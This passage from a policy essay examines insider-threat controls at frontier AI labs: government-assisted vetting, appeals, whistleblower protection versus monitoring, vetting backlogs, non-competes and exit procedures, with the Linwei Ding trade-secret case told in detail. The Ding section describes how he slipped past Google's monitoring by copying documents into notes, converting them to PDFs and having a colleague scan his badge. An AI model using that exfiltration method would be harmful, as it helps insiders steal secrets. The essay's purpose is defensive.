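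Searching the government's files would fill the biggest gap in private vetting. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab would then have no counterintelligence report to show the applicant, which would answer much of Lyons's objection. But the lab would have to act on advice it couldn't check, and that advice might be wrong because, for example, the government had confused two men named Li Wei.

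A lab might have other reasons to hesitate. The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. A company in a dispute with the government may not want officials advising on which of its researchers to trust, and researchers who have criticized the government may worry about what their files contain. A written rule that the recommendations be based only on evidence of foreign influence or crime would reduce that worry, especially if an inspector general could check that the agencies followed it.

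### Appeals for rejected employees

Employees who fail a lab's private vetting have no general right to the statement of reasons or the hearing that the clearance system offers contractors' staff. Most private jobs in California are "at will," so the employer can end them without giving a reason, but not for an illegal reason such as national origin. The duties to share background reports give people a chance to correct mistakes, but don't entitle them to a hearing or a second opinion.

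Government help could leave staff worse off. NSPM-11 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If a lab moved an engineer off her project because of a secret recommendation, she might not know the recommendation existed. She could sue the lab for discrimination, but would struggle to prove her case without knowing why it moved her.

Appeals would also make the vetting more accurate. Suppose a lab's checks flag 50 employees, of whom 49 are honest and one is a malicious insider. If an appeal clears 80% of the honest employees and has a 10% chance of clearing the insider, the lab accepts a small risk so that about 39 honest people can return to work. The lab can keep all 50 away from the weights until their appeals end, so a quick decision matters most to the honest employees.

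A fair process could copy parts of the clearance system. The lab would give the employee a written summary with the sensitive details removed, and someone outside her management chain would hear her reply. A lawyer with a clearance could read evidence the government won't release and argue on her behalf, as "special advocates" do in some British national-security cases. The lawyer usually can't discuss that evidence with the employee, so the employee might still be unable to explain an innocent meeting or a mistaken name.

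A lab also doesn't have to fire someone who loses access. It could move an employee with unresolved foreign ties to work that doesn't involve model weights, without telling her colleagues that she failed a security check. This is easier at a company with thousands of employees than at a small lab where nearly everyone uses the same systems.

### Monitoring and whistleblowers

An employee preparing to report a danger can look much like a thief, because she may open files outside her own project, copy some of them and contact someone outside the company. Flagging these actions doesn't show whether she is going to a regulator or a competitor, and she may decide that reporting the danger isn't worth the risk.

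The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone, including the server engineer from Chengdu, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. SB 53 covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer might not qualify, even if she were the first to notice that someone had disabled a safeguard.

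The EU code lists a published whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliation among its examples of a healthy risk culture. Its wording is firmer on background checks, which signatories "will" carry out or replace with an equivalent. A lab could therefore put more effort into watching its staff than into protecting those who speak up.

Need-to-know rules add to the problem because fewer people learn about each danger. Suppose ten employees know about a serious fault and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If fear of monitoring halves each person's chance, it falls to 65%. If the lab also tells only three people about the project, it falls to 27%.

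These figures are only illustrative. Monitoring may also help whistleblowers. Logs can prove that a manager ordered someone to remove a safeguard, and they can show that an accused employee opened only the files relevant to her report. To help whistleblowers in this way, the logs must be readable by people outside management.

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. A lab with heavy monitoring would have to keep that channel out of its ordinary logs, or the security team could identify the sender from the time of a message. The lab could also let staff contact regulators and lawyers from a system that their managers can't inspect. A spy might use the same route to smuggle out secrets, so the lab could limit file sizes to block the transfer of model weights, which a whistleblower rarely needs to send.

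## Departing engineers, fast hiring and staff turnover

Limits on file size help protect model weights, but an engineer who plans to start a competing company may want only documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files in 2022 and 2023, while getting involved with startups in China. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

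### What Ding copied

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics chips run AI work efficiently in Google's data centers. A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing, since he began copying files three years later. By then he was a permanent resident, so a rule against foreign persons like the one in Lutnick's letter wouldn't have covered him.

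The copying began on May 21, 2022 and lasted almost a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The files described the AI chips Google designs, the systems that link thousands of them, and the software that divides work among them. The trade secrets in the indictment don't include model weights, so a two-person rule for weights wouldn't have applied.

Google logged file transfers and used software to monitor some of the data leaving its network. Ding copied material from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, perhaps because the PDFs no longer looked like the original files. If Google had blocked uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, he would have needed a slower method, such as photographing his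 screen. A reviewer who checked Google's record of the uploads could also have exposed him in 2022.

A stricter need-to-know rule might have reduced what Ding could take. According to the indictment, Google gave access to the trade secrets only to employees whose jobs related to them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Both claims could be true, because prosecutors counted only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. But Ding's job gave him access to those 105, and a rule that let him do his job would still have left him many documents to steal.

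### Two startups in China

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered to make Ding chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent nearly five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for training large AI models.

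Google's employment contract banned outside work that competed with its business, but Ding didn't tell the company about either startup. The SL5 draft's requirement to report foreign contacts would also have relied on him to be honest. Google also told employees to report remote work abroad. A manager who knew about a five-month stay in China could have asked what Ding was doing there, although he might have lied. Regular checks of American court and credit records would probably have missed both startups. A search of Chinese business records would have had a better chance of finding Zhisuan, if a lab could confirm that the Linwei Ding in the records was its employee.

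In November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a startup program. That week he circulated a company document that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." According to the indictment, an affiliate of MiraclePlus received 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for investment. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing.

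### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Six days later he told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's information in his possession.

Google left Ding's network access in place. If the investigator had searched the logs for all of his past transfers that day, they would have found the earlier uploads he hadn't mentioned. The search would have needed no new vetting powers or software. Ding still had the files after he signed the statement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of*, he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks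 before he resigned.

He resigned by email on December 26, 18 days after promising to stay. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. The resignation alone should have prompted a second look at his account, but Google did not act until three days later, when it learned about the Beijing pitch. The Wire China reports that this information came from a tip. Google then suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his activity history. It found the first upload more than 19 months after he made it.

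Security staff also checked camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building. It showed another employee scanning his badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. That employee, his former intern, said Ding had asked for the scans so that he would seem to be at the office. If the employee had refused and reported the request, Ding could have been exposed weeks earlier.

The badge trick could also have exposed Ding. Google had an alert for accounts that logged in from one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another. It could have caught a scan in California during a login from China, although Ding may have hidden his location. The indictment describes the alert, but its account of how Google caught him doesn't mention the alert being triggered.

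Google collected his work laptop and phone from his home on January 4, and the FBI searched the home two days later, the day before his flight.

### The verdict and what followed

The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of espionage. His lawyers had argued that he never used, sold or passed on the documents. They also said Google labeled documents carelessly, giving the example of a cartoon marked "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

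In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions. He wrote in his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that the evidence didn't show Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government when he took the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent program only in late 2023, months after most of the copying. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's proven motive was closer to an ordinary founder's ambition, so a lab looking only for foreign agents might not have watched him closely enough.

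On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervision and more than $189,000 in restitution. The fine was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range for his offenses, zero to six months, too low. Ding's sentence was still far shorter than Teixeira's 15 years.

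The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's AI progress depended on stolen secrets.

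### When the new employer is another lab

xAI has sued a former engineer who went to OpenAI. Mint describes xAI's claim as similar to those in litigation between OpenAI and Apple over employees who allegedly took confidential files to their new jobs. These claims in civil suits have less weight than the verdict against Ding, which followed an 11-day trial where prosecutors had to prove the theft beyond a reasonable doubt.

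Most checks designed to find spies would miss an engineer who took files from one San Francisco lab to another, so the lab she was leaving would have to detect the copying. She might have no foreign contacts, debts or secret employer, and a job offer from a competitor isn't suspicious because good researchers get many of them.

It is hard to tell how often people move between the leading labs. Mint reports that employees change companies frequently and that the leading labs have quickly hired thousands of people, but it gives no headcount, yearly hiring rate or average length of stay. The number of lawsuits wouldn't be a good measure of movement, since most people who change jobs probably take no files, and a lab may prefer to settle a theft quietly.

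Fast hiring had worried security specialists for some time. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said some smaller AI companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all," according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). Investors were pressing these companies to launch products quickly. The frontier labs have since added controls, but someone still has to decide what each new employee's account and permissions should include.

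### How many people would be waiting

Vetting takes time, so a lab that hires quickly can end up with many people who can't yet do the jobs it hired them for. The average number waiting equals the number who start vetting each year multiplied by the average processing time in years. This is Little's law, which holds for any steady queue.

Suppose a lab hires 2,000 people a year and each check takes 120 days. On average, about 660 people (2,000 × 120/365) are waiting for their checks to finish. The table compares this lab with one that hires the same number but vets only 200 of them. Both hiring figures are assumptions. The longest check time in the table is close to the government's average for an initial Top Secret clearance.

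| Average processing time | Waiting, if all 2,000 hires need vetting | Waiting, if 200 hires need vetting |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 164 | 16 |
| 75 days | 411 | 41 |
| 120 days | 658 | 66 |
| 240 days | 1,315 | 132 |

If background checks took 240 days, the lab would lose about 1,300 person-years of restricted work every year. Staff could do other work while they waited, so not all of that time would be wasted. But a researcher who joined to study a model's weights might not accept eight months of unrelated work, especially if a competitor would let her start immediately.

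When turnover is higher, employees spend a larger share of their time at the lab waiting to be vetted. A 240-day wait takes up about 16% of that time if they stay for four years on average, and a third if they stay for two. Even a lab that isn't growing has to keep vetting replacements. With 5,000 employees and 15% leaving each year, it would need 750 replacements a year, and about 490 people would be waiting at any time.

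The formula assumes that the vetting team can keep up with hiring. If 2,000 people join each year and the team can finish only 1,800 cases, the queue grows by 200 cases a year, which adds about 40 days to the wait each year. A lab that doubles its hiring without enlarging its vetting team could therefore build up a backlog quickly, and would then be tempted to make the checks less thorough.

### Clearances that move with the employee

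Defense contractors avoid some of this delay because an engineer who changes companies can often keep her eligibility. Her new employer takes over as sponsor without having to order a new investigation, although an unresolved alert or the approval for a compartment can still delay her.

Frontier labs have no system for recognizing each other's vetting. If one lab spent four months vetting a researcher and a competitor then hired her, the competitor would have to start again. If labs agreed on a common standard and 400 of the 2,000 hires a year arrived with valid vetting, the number waiting at any time would fall from about 1,315 to 1,050, assuming each case takes 240 days.

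A shared vetting scheme would require labs to trust each other's checks, and a mistake would follow a person from company to company. An independent body could run the scheme, record only whether someone had passed, and hear appeals. The new lab should still do its own check for the access the new job involves, because someone vetted to test a phone app may now be asking to handle model weights.

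### Ways to shorten the wait

Provisional access lets people start before their checks are complete, which is risky if they get full access. If checks took 240 days, the lab in the example would have more than 1,300 unvetted people with full permissions. A safer version would let new hires use models with safeguards on and read the code for their own project, but not access weights or unsafeguarded models. Most product engineers could do useful work under those limits.

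Staff can also become a threat after the provisional period ends. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he copied the first file. Close monitoring limited to a new hire's first eight months would have ended long before then.

Another option is to finish vetting before someone starts. California restricts questions about convictions, so much of this has to happen after a conditional offer. If the new hire needs 30 days to leave her old job, a 30-day check adds almost no delay, but a 240-day check still delays her start by seven months. Vetting all the finalists before choosing one would shorten the wait for whoever is hired, but with three finalists for each of 2,000 jobs, the lab would have to carry out 6,000 checks.

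A small vetted core would do more than either. The lab could hire people into ordinary jobs, then vet those it wants to move to restricted work. They would be productive while they waited, and the lab could consider their conduct at work. The lab would have to start vetting replacements before people left. If the core had 100 people who stayed for two years on average, it would need 50 replacements a year. If vetting took 240 days, about 33 people would have to be in vetting at any time to keep the core at full strength.

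The core will be hard to keep small if ordinary research takes place on the protected network, as in the SL5 draft. A lab would have to redesign its work so that most researchers can run experiments without direct access to weights.

### What a departing researcher may take

A departing engineer takes her knowledge with her, and California law leaves her largely free to use her skills elsewhere. The state has long refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a competitor after they leave, with narrow exceptions such as for someone who sells a business. Since 2024, California has barred employers from enforcing these clauses even when the employee signed the contract in another state.

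An engineer can therefore leave Anthropic on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday. But Anthropic can forbid her from working for a competitor while she is its employee. Google's contract with Ding made the same distinction. He could have resigned in 2022 and founded Zhisuan openly, as long as he didn't take Google's secrets with him.

Trade-secret law protects information that a company benefits from keeping secret and takes reasonable steps to protect. It can cover a chip design or the exact settings for a training run, but not an engineer's general skill, such as the ability to spot why training has gone wrong. Using a memorized secret is no more legal than using a copied one, but it is much harder to prove.

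Many cases fall between theft and the ordinary use of experience. Suppose a researcher knows that her old lab spent six months on a method that failed. If her new team proposes the same method, she may steer them away from it without mentioning the old experiment. The new lab saves six months, and no log at either company records a theft. She may not know whether her advice came from a protected result or from experience.

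Her old employer would have trouble stopping her in advance. California courts don't accept the argument that someone will inevitably use an old employer's secrets in a new job. Federal trade-secret law also doesn't let a judge block a job merely because of what the person knows. The employer needs evidence that she has misused its secrets or threatens to.

Some other places allow non-compete clauses. British courts, for example, can enforce them if they are reasonable, so a lab in London may be able to keep a researcher from joining competitors for some months. The delay is useful because the field changes quickly. If the computing power needed for a given result still halves every eight months, after a year the field needs only about 35% as much, and some of what she remembers is out of date. But a non-compete clause also keeps a skilled person from working in her field, even if she has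 no intention of sharing confidential information. Researchers might avoid labs that impose these clauses. Free movement between companies also helps spread good safety methods.

Need-to-know rules limit what a departing engineer can take. They also help a lab show in court that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Ding's lawyers argued that Google hadn't, because 160,000 people had access. The jury convicted him anyway, but a lab with a shorter access list would have an easier case.

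### Exit procedures

A lab has to complete most of a good exit procedure before the employee's last day. When someone resigns, the lab should immediately limit her access to what she needs to hand over her work. It should also cancel her keys and access tokens and shut down any AI agents running under her name, since an agent could keep running after she leaves. Carlin advised AI companies in 2024 to list their confidential data and who can access it. Without such a list, a lab can't be sure that it has closed every account.

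The lab should then review her file transfers, and it may need to look back many months. Ding finished most of his copying on May 2, 2023, almost eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last 90 days would have found the December uploads but missed the original 1,000 files. Searching the whole period of employment takes more storage and computing power, but the lab can automate most of it.

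Deep reviews of every departing employee would also expose a lot of innocent behavior, such as downloading pay records, copying contact details and saving work samples. Reviewers have to distinguish this from copying a collection of chip designs, and shouldn't treat a resignation as evidence of guilt. Staff who expect a hostile investigation may hide their plans until the last moment, which gives the lab less time to protect anything.

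On an employee's last day, the lab collects her devices and reminds her what she has agreed to keep secret. For restricted projects, a security officer can also formally debrief her ("read her out"), as the government does when someone leaves a compartmented program. A signed statement that she has deleted everything is useful because, if it is false, it can later help prove deceit. But Ding signed such a statement while he still had the files, so the lab should check whatever it can. It can search its own systems and the laptop she returns, but it usually can't search her personal accounts without her consent or a court order.

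The lab that hires her needs precautions too. It can tell her in writing not to bring any files, block transfers from her personal storage and, for a few months, keep her off a project that closely matches her old one. These steps protect the lab from a lawsuit like those Mint describes. They also give an honest engineer an easy answer if her new manager asks how her old lab trained its models.
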